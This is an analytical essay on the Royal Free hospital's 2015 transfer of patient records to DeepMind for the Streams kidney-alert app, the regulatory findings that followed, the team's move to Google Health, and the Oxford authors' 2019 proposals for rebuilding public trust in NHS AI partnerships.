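# Morley, Taddeo and Floridi on Google Health, the NHS and the trust deficit

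## The Royal Free data deal and DeepMind Health's move to Google

In November 2019 *The Lancet Digital Health* published a short comment by Jessica Morley, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford on Google Health's work with the UK's National Health Service (NHS). According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Action needed now to increase public trust in use of AI* (2019), the three argued that the public did not trust AI in health care, and that Google Health and the NHS could change this through transparency, independent governance and engagement with the people affected.

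The events behind the comment began in 2015 at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that ran three hospitals, in Hampstead, Barnet and Enfield. Its doctors wanted to detect acute kidney injury earlier. This sudden loss of kidney function is often a sign that a patient is deteriorating, and it can lead to dialysis or death. When a University College London project to develop a detection system stopped, the Royal Free and the university took the idea to DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind had no experience of providing health care.

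Two accounts describe the deal in detail. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, reconstructed it from contracts and freedom of information requests. Hodson was the journalist who had broken the story, so theirs is a critics' version. Williams (2023), the High Court judge in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor*, reviewed the events with sworn evidence from Google's side, and his chronology corrects the critics' on a few points. Williams struck out the case, a damages claim on behalf of the patients, because not every patient in the class had a viable claim.

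### The agreement and the transfer

Google UK Limited and the Royal Free signed an eight-page information sharing agreement on 29 September 2015 with two stated purposes. The first was a set of safety alerts for acute kidney injury, which became the phone app Streams. The second was much broader and covered real-time analytics, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", on a platform then called Patient Rescue. Google and DeepMind have maintained ever since that they dropped the broader project and processed Royal Free data only for Streams, and the patients' lawyers could not contradict them. But Powles and Hodson pointed out that no clause ruled out machine learning on the data or forbade linking the records to other data that Google held. The agreement did require Google to mask patients' identities before using the records for anything other than their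 care, and to return or destroy everything identifiable by 29 September 2017.

The Royal Free's systems generated an electronic message each time something happened to a patient in hospital. DeepMind was to receive the messages about admissions, discharges, transfers, test orders and test results. A message could include the patient's name, date of birth, address, sex and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's free-text notes. The data also included coded histories of past diagnoses and procedures, and the results of blood tests that local GPs had sent to the Royal Free's laboratories, so some people in the dataset may never have visited its hospitals.

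Powles and Hodson, relying on a freedom of information answer from the Royal Free, wrote that data began flowing to DeepMind on 18 November 2015. Williams put the start in October. The Royal Free had its existing secure feed to University College London switched to DeepMind, and sent the historical records in one batch at about the same time. It sent up to four years of records, not the five usually reported. The agreement covered five years, but much of the older data turned out to be of poor quality or in the wrong format.

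The number of patients in the transferred dataset is uncertain. In 2016 reporters gave 1.6 million as the number of people the three hospitals saw in a year, and the regulator later used the same figure for the number of people in the dataset. Google has not disputed it, but both sides in the court case said that nobody could calculate the total precisely.

Both sides in court accepted that nobody had asked the patients for consent, told them about the transfer or given them a chance to opt out.

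DeepMind announced its Streams app on 24 February 2016, along with a group of outside reviewers called the Independent Review Panel. The app used a decision rule that NHS England had issued in 2014. The rule compares a patient's blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, with earlier results and generates an alert if the level has risen too far. Streams sent that alert to a clinician's iPhone with the patient's history attached. The rule involves no machine learning, and DeepMind said so publicly, but it did not disclose how many records it held or what kind. It also did not disclose a memorandum of understanding, signed four weeks before the launch, in which it and the Royal Free planned a five-year partnership reaching well beyond kidneys. The memorandum came out in June through another freedom of information request.

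*New Scientist* had by then obtained the data agreement, and on 29 April 2016 it disclosed the scale of the deal. The records would include information about people with HIV, drug overdoses and abortions, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Google AI Has Access To 1.6M People's NHS Records*. A Google spokesperson told MedCity News (2016) that DeepMind had made "all this public" on its website two months earlier. Powles and Hodson contradict this, saying that the February announcement did not mention the volume or kind of data. In May the Royal Free drew attention to an opt-out, about six months after it had sent the records.

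### Five patients in six

UK data protection law distinguishes the data controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, from the data processor, which handles them on the controller's instructions. The controller carries most of the liability. Formally, the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind the processor. Powles and Hodson doubted that this matched the facts, because DeepMind was structuring and storing the data with expertise the hospital lacked, and a company that in practice decides how to use data is a controller whatever its contract says. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, disagreed. The Commissioner's letter to the hospital, quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, described the relationship as one of controller to processor, so the legal blame fell on the Royal Free.

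Medical staff also owe their patients a duty of confidence, which is separate from data protection law. They may still share records with one another for direct care, meaning the prevention, investigation or treatment of illness in an identified individual. If a patient agrees to an operation, for example, the surgeon may assume that the patient also agrees to the recovery nurse seeing the notes. This is called implied consent. To share identifiable records for other purposes, a hospital normally needs explicit consent or approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, a procedure for using confidential records lawfully without asking each patient. The Royal Free used neither, as the Court of Appeal judges Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) recorded in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*. It relied on implied consent for direct care for every patient in the dataset.

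Acute kidney injury affects one in six in-patients, according to Royal Free London's *New app helping improve patient care*. Powles and Hodson argued that if DeepMind held the records only to help treat that condition, it had no direct care relationship with as many as five sixths of the patients, and implied consent did not cover them.

They called the proportion "very unclear", with good reason. Streams monitors patients as well as flagging them, so someone whose blood test comes back normal has arguably had some care from it, which lowers the uncovered share below five sixths. But one in six is a share of in-patients, and the dataset also held outpatients, people who had finished their treatment and never come back, and some who had died, which raises the share again. The argument doesn't depend much on the exact fraction, because a person who never had the blood test could not set off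 an alert, and the hospital needed some other legal basis for each such person.

Stephen Powis, the Royal Free's medical director, defended the transfer as necessary and proportionate in a letter to the National Data Guardian, the independent adviser on the confidentiality of health and care data in England (Royal Free London's *Request for information*, July 2016). He argued that a doctor treating a patient with failing kidneys wants to know immediately about earlier kidney injuries, kidney stones or a transplant, and that a gap in the history could cause avoidable harm. He added that the app would show only the records of the patient being treated, while the rest would stay in storage.

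This is a serious clinical point, and the NHS rule itself calls for a year of past creatinine results. Powles and Hodson replied that, by the same reasoning, DeepMind would be entitled to the records of everyone in the NHS, since anyone might need Streams one day. They suggested that the app fetch a patient's history only after the relevant blood test. Powis had already dismissed working from the existing NHS systems as impossible in his letter.

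Timing hurt the hospital's case more, because DeepMind held the records for over a year while clinicians were only testing Streams, in short windows from December 2015 onwards. The app did not go into live use until early 2017. In February 2017 the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, told the Royal Free that it had shared the data on an "inappropriate legal basis". Sky News and Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017) made her view public in May. Because doctors could not yet rely on the app, she considered any help it gave to patients secondary to the purpose of the transfer.

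### The ruling, the audit and the closure

The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reached much the same conclusion. Denham's office, the ICO, announced on 3 July 2017, in *Royal Free* (2017), that the hospital had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. Digital Health set out the four principles of the Act that the Royal Free had breached:

- Data must be processed fairly and lawfully. Patients did not know about the processing, and the hospital had no valid basis for satisfying its duty of confidence.
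- Data must be adequate, relevant and not excessive. Denham found the number of records out of proportion to the test.
- Processing must respect people's rights. Patients who did not know about the test could not object to it.
- The controller must have proper technical and organisational controls, which include a sound contract with its processor.

Denham could have fined the Royal Free up to £500,000 but did not. The hospital instead signed an undertaking that required it to establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials, set out how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an audit whose results the Commissioner would see and could publish. It kept using Streams in the meantime. There was no finding against DeepMind, but the company admitted that it had thought too much about clinicians and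 too little about patients and the public.

Google later told the High Court that the Commissioner had misunderstood the tests. It said clinicians had opened the records of only 200 to 300 kidney patients, while everyone else's stayed unread in the app's database. According to Sharp and colleagues, Williams accepted that figure, but they did not need to settle the point to decide the appeal. On Google's account the intrusion was smaller, but this does little to answer the charge that the hospital shared too much data, because a test that needed 300 records is a poor reason for handing over 1.6 million.

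The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and reported in May 2018. It concluded in *Digital health and medical confidentiality* (2018) that the Royal Free's use of Streams was lawful and complied with data protection law, though there was room for improvement. According to the summary that Royal Free London published, the auditors also found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams and only under the hospital's direction, that the app contained no AI, and that nothing cast doubt on the security of the data. *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) lists the recommendations that concerned DeepMind, which were that the company accept a duty to warn the Royal Free if its instructions seemed to break the law, keep checking on staff with remote access, and agree to end the 2016 memorandum.

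The audit and the ruling mostly dealt with different periods, although Computer Weekly presented them as contradictory. Denham had judged the testing of 2015 and 2016, while the auditors chiefly examined the arrangements in force in 2018. They did conflict on one point, because Linklaters also concluded that the testing had breached no duty of confidence, which the National Data Guardian rejected. Denham's office closed the matter in July 2019. The Royal Free had done everything it had undertaken to do, and the office had "no further outstanding concerns regarding the current processing". That statement covered only the current processing, so the finding about the tests still stood.

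### The move to Google

DeepMind had meanwhile reopened the argument on 13 November 2018, when its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman announced, with Dominic King, that the Streams team would join Google. King, a former NHS surgeon, led the team. They wanted Streams to become "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere" and said decisions about patient data would stay with the hospitals (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google*). The move also ended the Independent Review Panel.

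Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link or associate the hospitals' records with Google's "accounts, products or services". In a Twitter post reproduced by Gizmodo Australia (2018), Powles called the announcement "trust demolition" and accused DeepMind of doing exactly what it had promised not to do. The campaign group medConfidential also cited the earlier assurances, Silicon UK reported in *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. King replied, according to Computer Weekly, that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent.

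There is no evidence that anyone joined a patient's record to a Google account, so Suleyman's promise held if it covered only accounts. But he had also said "products", and Streams was about to become a Google product, so it is difficult to see how its data could avoid being associated with one. Powles and Hodson had warned in 2017 that the assurance had little or no legal footing in the Royal Free's dealings with the company.

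The transfer took ten months, and DeepMind (2019) confirmed on 18 September 2019 that its health team was now part of Google Health. Two days later, *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (Digital Health, 2019) named the five NHS trusts that had moved their agreements across: the Royal Free, Imperial College Healthcare, Taunton and Somerset, Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London Hospitals. The last two had research projects with DeepMind. Taunton had stopped using the Streams app after a pilot in 2018 but had two years left on its contract. Only the Royal Free and Imperial still used the app. The Royal Free, which was also moving Streams onto Google's cloud servers, stopped using it to detect kidney injury in about November 2019, the month the comment appeared.

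The sixth partner, Yeovil District Hospital in Somerset, declined. It had signed a five-year contract for Streams in 2017, HSJ reported, but decided after working with the DeepMind team that the app was "not necessary for our organisation at the current time". The hospital raised no privacy objection in its statement, and it remained what it called an "anchor partner" of Google Health.

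## What Morley, Taddeo and Floridi argued

Morley, Taddeo and Floridi published their comment two months after Google Health took over DeepMind's health team. They wanted the work with the NHS to succeed, and wrote that a "deficit of trust" was the "fundamental problem" in "unlocking" the opportunities of such collaborations. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) quote this central claim in *Before and beyond trust* to dispute it.

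Morley co-edited *Artificial Intelligence* (Joshi and Morley, 2019), the main AI report from NHSX, a unit that ministers had recently set up to speed up the digitisation of health and care. The report set out the policy groundwork for the NHS AI Lab, a new £250 million programme, and a chapter she co-wrote uses "we" to mean NHSX. She was therefore already helping to write the AI policy of the health service she was advising, and that policy was to adopt the technology.

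### The diagnosis

The argument starts from what the NHS stands to gain. In *How to design a governable digital health ecosystem*, a preprint from earlier in 2019, Morley and Floridi described a service under strain. At the end of 2018, more patients had waited six weeks or longer for a key diagnostic test than at any time in ten years, and about 23% of UK deaths in 2017 counted as avoidable. AI systems could already estimate bone age, diagnose retinal disease and quantify cardiac risk faster and more consistently than people could. Morley and Floridi conceded that these tasks were not especially difficult, but a health service with an ageing population and tight funding has good reason to automate that kind of work.

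Morley, Taddeo and Floridi next argued that the public does not trust the technology. In the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, Morley attributed this in part to recent incidents involving patients' records and to clinicians not yet having seen AI make a real difference on the front line.

The Royal Free affair fits the first cause, even though Streams contained no AI. A dispute about records had hurt the reputation of a technology that the app did not use. This rather helps Morley, Taddeo and Floridi's case. Floridi warned that people might lose trust "not only in Google Health, but also in AI health solutions", so one company's mistakes can harm every other developer, and the patients who would have benefited. The NHS had already had a similar experience with care.data, a scheme to collect GP records centrally, which it dropped after public protest.

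The second cause is about clinicians but the claim is about the public, and the press release does not connect the two. A plausible link is that patients mostly encounter new technology through their doctors, who cannot vouch for it if they have seen no benefit from it. There was little benefit to see in 2019. Joshi and Morley counted 132 AI products for diagnosis or screening, covering 70 conditions, but just under half of the products on offer worldwide had market authorisation, and only a third of UK developers expected to be ready for large-scale use within a year.

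Floridi concluded that if Google Health and the NHS did nothing, the result would be "a stifling of innovation and considerable opportunity costs", by which he meant the benefits that the NHS would forgo. This is the strongest part of the argument because it counters the idea that refusing the technology is the safe choice. A patient whose disease a rejected tool would have caught early is also harmed, even though that harm goes unreported.

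Morley thought the remedies "need not be complicated". The authors addressed three of them to Google Health and the NHS.

### Engagement

The first was that the two organisations should engage regularly with the people a new technology affects, and let them give feedback and shape the system. At the Royal Free this would have meant talking to patients before the transfer of records began in October 2015. Patients could then have asked why an app for kidney injury needed the history of someone who had never had the relevant blood test. Consulting some patients would not have given the hospital a legal basis for the transfer, since it would not have had the consent of each. But the hospital would have heard the objection before it sent the data, rather than from a journalist six months later.

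DeepMind Health was already doing a lot of engagement by the time it joined Google. It had a user group of more than 50 patients and carers, and ran focus groups, workshops and a day-long summit in January 2018. In its second annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), the company's own outside reviewers, found that no other area of the company's work had changed so radically in a year. The panel also found that user group members felt valued but were not always sure of their role. The group had too few people from poorer communities and ethnic minorities. The company paid members in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which the reviewers thought was hardest on those with the least money. Engagement worked best where patients had a specific task, as in a research project on breast screening.

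Morley, Taddeo and Floridi wanted those affected to "shape the system", a larger role than a user group has. The press release leaves open who counts as affected, who would choose their representatives, and what happens if they say no.

Morley and Floridi's preprint adds some detail. They took up the idea of "society-in-the-loop" from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. They argued that designers should begin by finding out what the public requires of a system, and should treat people as "real interlocutors", not just as stakeholders. Designers also have to keep asking, because social norms change and a red line that people agree on today may be wrong in five years. Under their proposal, companies would be responsible for the tools they build, and the state for policy and coordination. Researchers and charities would make sure that users' knowledge reached the designers, and NHS buyers and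 clinicians would check products against what the public had asked for.

Morley, Taddeo and Floridi acknowledged that continuous engagement is a running cost, and expected organisations to find it hard to justify when greater trust brings no measurable financial return. This is hard to reconcile with Morley's assurance in the press release. A simple measure can still be expensive, but an organisation that pays for it every year and cannot show a return will be tempted to stop.

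### The Independent Review Board

The second recommendation was an Independent Review Board to "monitor, analyse, and address" issues at individual and collective levels. Morley and Floridi (2019) had used almost the same words three months earlier in *NHS AI Lab*, where they proposed an Ethics Advisory Board for the new lab and gave an example of what they meant by collective harm.

Morley, Taddeo and Floridi imagined software that takes a patient's symptoms and advises whether to stay at home, see a GP or go to hospital. If its developers trained it mostly on data from men, it may harm an individual woman by missing a heart attack when her symptoms are nausea and back pain. It may also be less accurate for some ethnic groups, because most medical datasets come largely from people of European descent. It may cause conflict between patients and doctors who disagree with its advice. A hospital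 may be unable to correct a fault because it cannot find out how the supplier's data were collected. Policymakers who rely on the software's output may send money to the wrong districts, and residents would have no way to prove it.

The NHS's code of conduct for such technology asked developers to think about their specific user, but gave the NHS bodies that buy it no guidance on effects on groups. In Joshi and Morley's survey, only about half of developers had sought ethical approval at the start of development, and almost a third either did not follow the code or were not sure whether they did. Morley and Floridi argued that the law determines only what people may do, and they wanted a standing body to judge what people ought to do.

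A board of this kind could have asked two kinds of question about the Royal Free deal: whether each patient's record needed to go to DeepMind, and whether a hospital should let a single company build the platform that would carry its clinical data for purposes well beyond kidney injury. The Information Commissioner's 2017 findings all concerned the first kind.

The press release does not specify the board's powers, so it is unclear whether the board could have changed anything. It names no one to set up the board, appoint its members or pay for it, and it includes no right to see contracts, power to halt a project or penalty for ignoring the board's advice. "Address" could mean anything from writing a letter to issuing a veto. The August paper gives more detail on membership, listing ethicists, policymakers, clinicians, patients, developers, academics, regulators and information governance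 experts as a minimum, but it does not specify powers either, and the board it proposed was only advisory.

### The panel DeepMind Health already had

These gaps matter because DeepMind Health had already tried outside oversight on unusually generous terms. Mustafa Suleyman personally chose the nine original members of its Independent Review Panel, who were unpaid, and wrote in the panel's first report that the company needed people "to yell at us". The nine included Julian Huppert, a former MP, who chaired the panel, and Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, whose sister journal published the comment.

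According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), its members had "almost unfettered access" to the company's work. They signed no secrecy agreements, were free to talk to the press, and saw the NHS contracts without redactions. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year to hire experts it chose. The panel spent £59,315 in the first year, and the company covered the difference. Some of the money paid for security testers, who found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, none above medium severity. The panel also commissioned a legal opinion on the Royal Free data.

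The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had been only a data processor, so any breach during the testing of Streams was legally a matter for the Royal Free. The panel's main limitation was that it had no role in reviewing the hospital, and it declined to comment further. It had also come too late, after the records had been transferred. Morley, Taddeo and Floridi addressed their proposals to both Google Health and the NHS. If the board they proposed had authority over both, it could have examined the hospital's decision as well as the company's conduct.

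In 2018 the panel turned to money and power. It drew up 12 principles for health technology companies that went beyond legal requirements, and DeepMind Health agreed that the panel would judge its work against them. Most covered expected topics such as privacy, security, transparency and evidence of effectiveness. Under three more pointed principles, a company should make sure that the patients and health services who supply data benefit from what it learns, avoid extracting excessive profits from the public sector, and promote competition.

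The reviewers could not establish how DeepMind Health meant to make money. They saw no plan to sell data or use it for advertising, and the contracts restricted what DeepMind could do with it. But they warned that without a public explanation people would suspect a hidden agenda. They also worried about the parent company. The law would still bind DeepMind Health whoever ran it, but much of what the reviewers admired was voluntary, and they asked, "could this all be ended?" They recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

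Dominic King replied for the company the same month in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He wrote that DeepMind was still developing its business model and was not charging for the early stages of its work. He addressed the issue of the parent company by pointing to the contracts, under which the hospitals stayed in control of the data.

Five months later DeepMind announced the move to Google, and the panel ended with it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had been a structure for "a UK entity" and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort. This explains why Google might want a different panel, but not why it should have none. Techzine, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, also attributed the panel's end to disagreements between the reviewers and DeepMind over access to information, whether the panel's recommendations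 were binding, and DeepMind's independence from Google. The complaint about access is hard to reconcile with the praise in the panel's own reports. The other two disagreements follow closely from what the panel had published in June.

DeepMind had kept the final say throughout. Under terms the panel accepted in 2018, its chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's Head of Applied AI would make the final decision. Horton was one of three reviewers due to step down that summer. Members would receive about £6,000 a year and would give the company five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. None of these terms was sinister, and the panel itself had asked for the pay. But a company can quickly abolish a review panel that depends on it for members and funding, and Morley, Taddeo and Floridi would have needed to say how their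 board would differ.

### Publishing the partnerships

The third recommendation was for Google Health and the NHS to publish the aims and scope of all their partnerships, and to commit to open evaluation and regular feedback. Of the three recommendations, this one would have made the clearest difference at the Royal Free. The February 2016 announcement left out the scale of the data, the broader purpose in the agreement and the plan for a five-year partnership, all of which an honest statement of scope would have had to include.

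Broad and Sasse (2016) had already written of a "data-trust deficit" in *Google deep in trust issues around use of UK patient data*, more than three years before the comment. They suggested that the Royal Free publish its data sharing agreements and put out open calls for help with its problems, backed by open tendering, so that other companies could compete. They also suggested that the NHS make publication a condition of sharing any personal data. That would give the rule some force, because a hospital could not lawfully act on an agreement it kept secret. The recommendation in the press release has no such condition.

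After the scandal, DeepMind had put its contracts with the Royal Free, Imperial, Taunton and Yeovil on its website with few redactions, and in June 2018 King promised to go on publishing such agreements. But when Google took over in September 2019, Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plan to publish its NHS contracts or to replace the panel. When the move was announced, a DeepMind spokesperson had said that the existing contracts and their limits on patient data remained in force, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears*. DeepMind's voluntary commitments, unlike these legal obligations, came with no such assurance, much as the panel had feared.

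Two months later, Morley, Taddeo and Floridi were asking Google for something close to what DeepMind had already been doing. In one respect they asked for less, since a company can describe the "aims and scope" of a partnership in a paragraph without publishing the contract. Such a description still has some value. When DeepMind consulted patients, the public and NHS staff about its values, every group ranked transparency first, but they cared more about the company's plans and priorities than about seeing contracts. Lawyers and journalists can use the contract to check whether the description is true, so the NHS would do best to publish both.

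Open evaluation addresses the other cause of the trust deficit, which is that clinicians had seen no results. In mid-2018 DeepMind had anecdotes from Royal Free nurses and some promising early figures for Streams, but it was still waiting for a peer-reviewed evaluation. An obligation to publish results, good or bad, would give doctors grounds for trusting a tool or refusing it. The press release does not specify who would carry out the evaluations, or whether publication must come before any data are transferred. At the Royal Free, the timing of publication would have determined whether patients learned of the deal in time to object.

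### Vendor lock-in

Taddeo added a warning that none of the three recommendations directly covers. She thought the benefits could be achieved if Google Health and the NHS followed the recommendations and policymakers stayed "wary of vendor lock-in", which occurs when a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that leaving is too costly or difficult.

The Independent Review Panel had raised the same danger in 2018. Its members did not want hospitals to be stuck with DeepMind Health after it had stopped making financial or clinical sense, and they worried that a service that was cheap for one generation might be expensive for the next. King's remark that DeepMind was not yet charging for its early work does not remove that worry, because companies often use low opening prices to win customers who later cannot leave. The design of Streams reassured the panel somewhat, because DeepMind used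 FHIR, an open standard for exchanging health records, and intended to build many of the app's features as modules that a hospital could swap for a competitor's.

Morley and Floridi's preprint makes a more ambitious proposal, borrowed from banking. European law requires a bank to give a rival service access to a customer's account data if the customer asks. They proposed the same for digital health, so that a patient dissatisfied with one provider could take their data to another, with official accreditation for the companies that receive it. This would help patients more than hospitals, because a hospital that changes supplier must also retrain staff and reconnect systems. But the mandatory data standards and open interfaces the scheme needs would make changing supplier easier for hospitals too.

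Yeovil and Taunton had shown that hospitals could do without Streams itself. Taddeo's warning applied better to the kind of platform that DeepMind and the Royal Free had planned in 2016, which a whole hospital would have come to rely on.

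## What critics and the companies said the real problem was

DeepMind and the Royal Free had given their own explanation of what went wrong two years before the comment. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, published on the day of the Information Commissioner's ruling, Suleyman and King (2017) conceded that DeepMind had underestimated both the complexity of the NHS and people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health. They wrote that the 2015 agreement "could have been much more detailed" and that the company should have publicised the work when it began. The corrections they listed included a fuller contract with the Royal Free in 2016, published contracts with later partners, outside reviewers and public events. On their account, the faults lay in testing and communication, and DeepMind and the hospital had largely dealt with them.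 They also maintained that the app was doing well, since nurses said it saved them up to two hours a day, and that the hospital had controlled the data throughout, with DeepMind acting only on its instructions.

### DeepMind's complaint to the journal

DeepMind had defended itself much more combatively seven weeks earlier. On 15 May 2017, King and five colleagues and advisers wrote to *Health and Technology*, which had published Powles and Hodson's paper, alleging 37 errors and ten breaches of the journal's guidelines. One objection was that only 28 of the paper's 102 references came from academic publications. In *Editorial DeepMind*, the journal's editor, Kun (2018), printed the letter in full and gave Powles and Hodson space to answer. He rejected the complaint about the guidelines, saying they were never a strict set of rules.

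The main legal dispute was over whether DeepMind was only a data processor or a joint controller. Powles and Hodson took an example from the Information Commissioner's guidance, in which a car rental firm hires a tracking company to help recover its cars. The rental firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company uses its own secret knowledge to decide what data to collect and how to analyse them, so it is more than a processor. They thought DeepMind's position was similar, arguably making it a joint controller that shared responsibility and liability for the data with the Royal Free.

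King and his colleagues cited the same guidance in reply. It reserves seven decisions for the controller, including whose data to collect, which items, for what purpose and for how long, but lets a processor choose the computer systems and the security. They said the Royal Free had made all seven decisions. They also quoted a clause of the 2015 agreement under which DeepMind would act on the hospital's instructions and use the data only to provide the agreed services. In their view, this already ruled out linking the records to Google accounts, so the agreement did not need a specific ban.

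The critics had said there was no written evidence that DeepMind would act only on instructions, but the clause is such evidence. However, the services in the agreement included the broad second project, with its analytics across many diagnoses, so the limits the clause set were very wide. In their reply, the two authors added that the Commissioner had accepted the label of processor without giving reasons, and that a company does not become a processor just by intending to be one. Still, only the Commissioner's view had legal consequences, and under it DeepMind was not to blame.

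King and his colleagues compared Streams to the software in a GP surgery, which often runs on an outside company's computers and holds the records of every registered patient, including healthy ones. Hospitals cannot know in advance who will develop a kidney injury. Powles and Hodson had given broken bones as an example of irrelevant medical history, but the DeepMind team replied that a quarter of elderly patients with a hip fracture develop a kidney injury.

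Their answer to the charge that nobody had told the patients was weaker. They replied that hospitals do not need consent for routine clinical software and could not practically obtain it on that scale. But telling people is much easier than getting their consent. Powles and Hodson had pointed to Connecting Care, a 2015 project to share records around Bristol, whose organisers wrote to everyone in the community and offered an opt-out. By July, Suleyman and King had conceded that DeepMind had not done enough to make patients aware of its work.

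### The clinician's conscience

The strongest official challenge to the Royal Free's defence came in 2018, after its auditors, Linklaters, had cleared the hospital of breaching confidence. Denham (2018), the Information Commissioner, asked the National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, for her opinion of Linklaters' reasoning. Processing that breaches a duty of confidence is also unlawful under data protection law, and Denham knew of no guidance on how hospitals could avoid such a breach when introducing a tool like Streams.

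The auditors had argued that sharing a record breaches no confidence if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The National Data Guardian (2018) declared her "fundamental disagreement" and wanted to judge confidentiality by what a patient could reasonably expect. The auditors had relied heavily on *Source Informatics*, a case about anonymised information decided before the Human Rights Act came into force, and she thought the courts had since moved towards the patient's expectations. She also rejected their view that a breach requires some detriment to the patient, arguing that the intrusion on privacy was enough. She acknowledged that only a court could settle the law.

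Much of the companies' defence depends on which test is right. Royal Free doctors had chosen the data and believed it was clinically necessary. That belief strongly supports the defence under the auditors' test but matters little under Caldicott's, because patients who had heard nothing about the project could hardly have expected a technology company to hold their records.

Her letter also gives a reason to reject the comparison with GP software, at least for the first year. GPs use their software to care for patients, whereas the Royal Free was still testing Streams, and she repeated her 2017 view that such testing was not direct care. She accepted that Streams had "undoubted value" but questioned using so much information about so many people for a system that would help comparatively few of them.

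The National Data Guardian's position creates a difficulty, because a hospital has to test an app properly before doctors rely on it, and some tests may need real records. She accepted this and asked for better guidance. She suggested that the more surprising or controversial a use of data is, the harder an organisation must work to bring it within patients' expectations. This gives Morley, Taddeo and Floridi a stronger argument for engagement than the one they made in the press release, because on her view a hospital that skips this work may also be breaking the law.

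### Market power

Powles and Hodson agreed that telling patients would have prevented much of the damage. But it would not have made the transfer lawful or changed what DeepMind stood to gain.

They blamed the NHS's safeguards as well as the company. Neither DeepMind nor the Royal Free had approached the Information Commissioner, the Health Research Authority or the medical devices regulator before the data moved. The only outside check was on a self-assessment form about computer security, which some 1,500 other organisations had used. The hospital began its privacy assessment after signing the agreement, and left out the effect on patients who would never have the relevant blood test. King and his colleagues replied that software for direct care doesn't need a regulator's approval and that a privacy assessment often follows the contract. Their first point depends on all of this being direct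 care, which the critics disputed.

DeepMind's research projects illustrate the argument about power more clearly than Streams does. Moorfields Eye Hospital was providing a million anonymised eye scans. DeepMind would use them to train software to detect disease, and would keep the resulting algorithms. Even if it published its findings, the rest of the NHS could benefit only by accepting DeepMind's terms or by paying somebody to repeat the training. Powles and Hodson expected rivals to become less willing and less able to catch up over time, and had heard anecdotally that start-ups were already avoiding areas where DeepMind was working.

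They did not think promises could fix this. Freedom of information law applies to a hospital but not to its supplier, so outsiders could learn about DeepMind's work only where it involved a public body. They compared the public's position to being questioned through a one-way mirror. They wanted the NHS to negotiate something in return, such as a stake in the products or a binding right to use them cheaply or for free. They also wanted it to tightly restrict the data and let several developers work on the same problem at once.

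King and his colleagues answered that DeepMind was not the first, since IBM, Microsoft, GE and Siemens had been selling such services to health systems for decades, and that it had acquired no ownership of any data. The point about ownership misses the critics' argument, because the advantage lay in the algorithms. The critics had also warned that Google and DeepMind could quickly gain a monopoly over health analytics, and the record on this is mixed. Five NHS trusts moved their agreements to Google in 2019, but Yeovil declined, and Taunton had already stopped using Streams. A hospital could therefore do without the app. The eye scans were different, because the company kept what it had learned from them whether or not a hospital stayed a customer. Taddeo's warning about vendor lock-in does not cover this problem.

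### Trust and reliance

Kerasidou and colleagues, writing with the comment in mind, made the more basic objection that trust should not be the goal at all.

Kerasidou and colleagues draw on philosophy to define trust as the belief that someone has the skill to do something and also has goodwill towards you. People can't produce this belief on request, so a person told to "trust me" will ask why unless they already trust the speaker. Trust also leaves people exposed, because the trusted party remains free to let them down. Patients accept that risk with doctors, who have professional duties to them and can be held to account. Asking the public to trust technology companies means asking people to carry the risk, because the companies have no comparable history or duties. Kerasidou and colleagues also cite legal research suggesting that, under English law, a clinician may have to answer for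 the defects of an AI system while the company that made it seems to be protected.

Morley, Taddeo and Floridi proposed reliance instead of trust, defining it as "dependence based on the likely prediction of another's behaviour". Reliance requires no goodwill, so a hospital can rely on a supplier that cares nothing for its patients, provided the supplier knows it would lose money by breaking the rules. Enforceable law makes the supplier's behaviour predictable and gives people a way to seek redress if something goes wrong. Trust might follow once the companies had earned it.

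This criticism of the comment is only partly fair. An independent board and published partnerships are institutional changes, not exercises in persuasion, and both could give people the reasons for trust that Kerasidou and colleagues say are missing. But the press release attaches no legal force to either. Kerasidou and colleagues also quote an earlier paper in which Floridi wrote that ethics as a form of regulation works only "in an environment of public trust and clear responsibilities". If he was right, an ethics board cannot be expected to create the trust it needs to work.

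The Royal Free affair is also a problem for the other side, because plenty of enforceable law existed in 2015. The hospital was subject to the Data Protection Act and a duty of confidence, and the Commissioner could fine it, but none of this stopped the transfer. The Commissioner ruled 21 months after the hospital signed the agreement and imposed no fine, and it was a journalist who had revealed the scale of the deal. A penalty deters only if someone is likely to find out in time, so reliance also needs publication, which in turn needs a penalty to enforce it. A legal duty to publish a data agreement before any records move would provide both.

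### What the public receives in return

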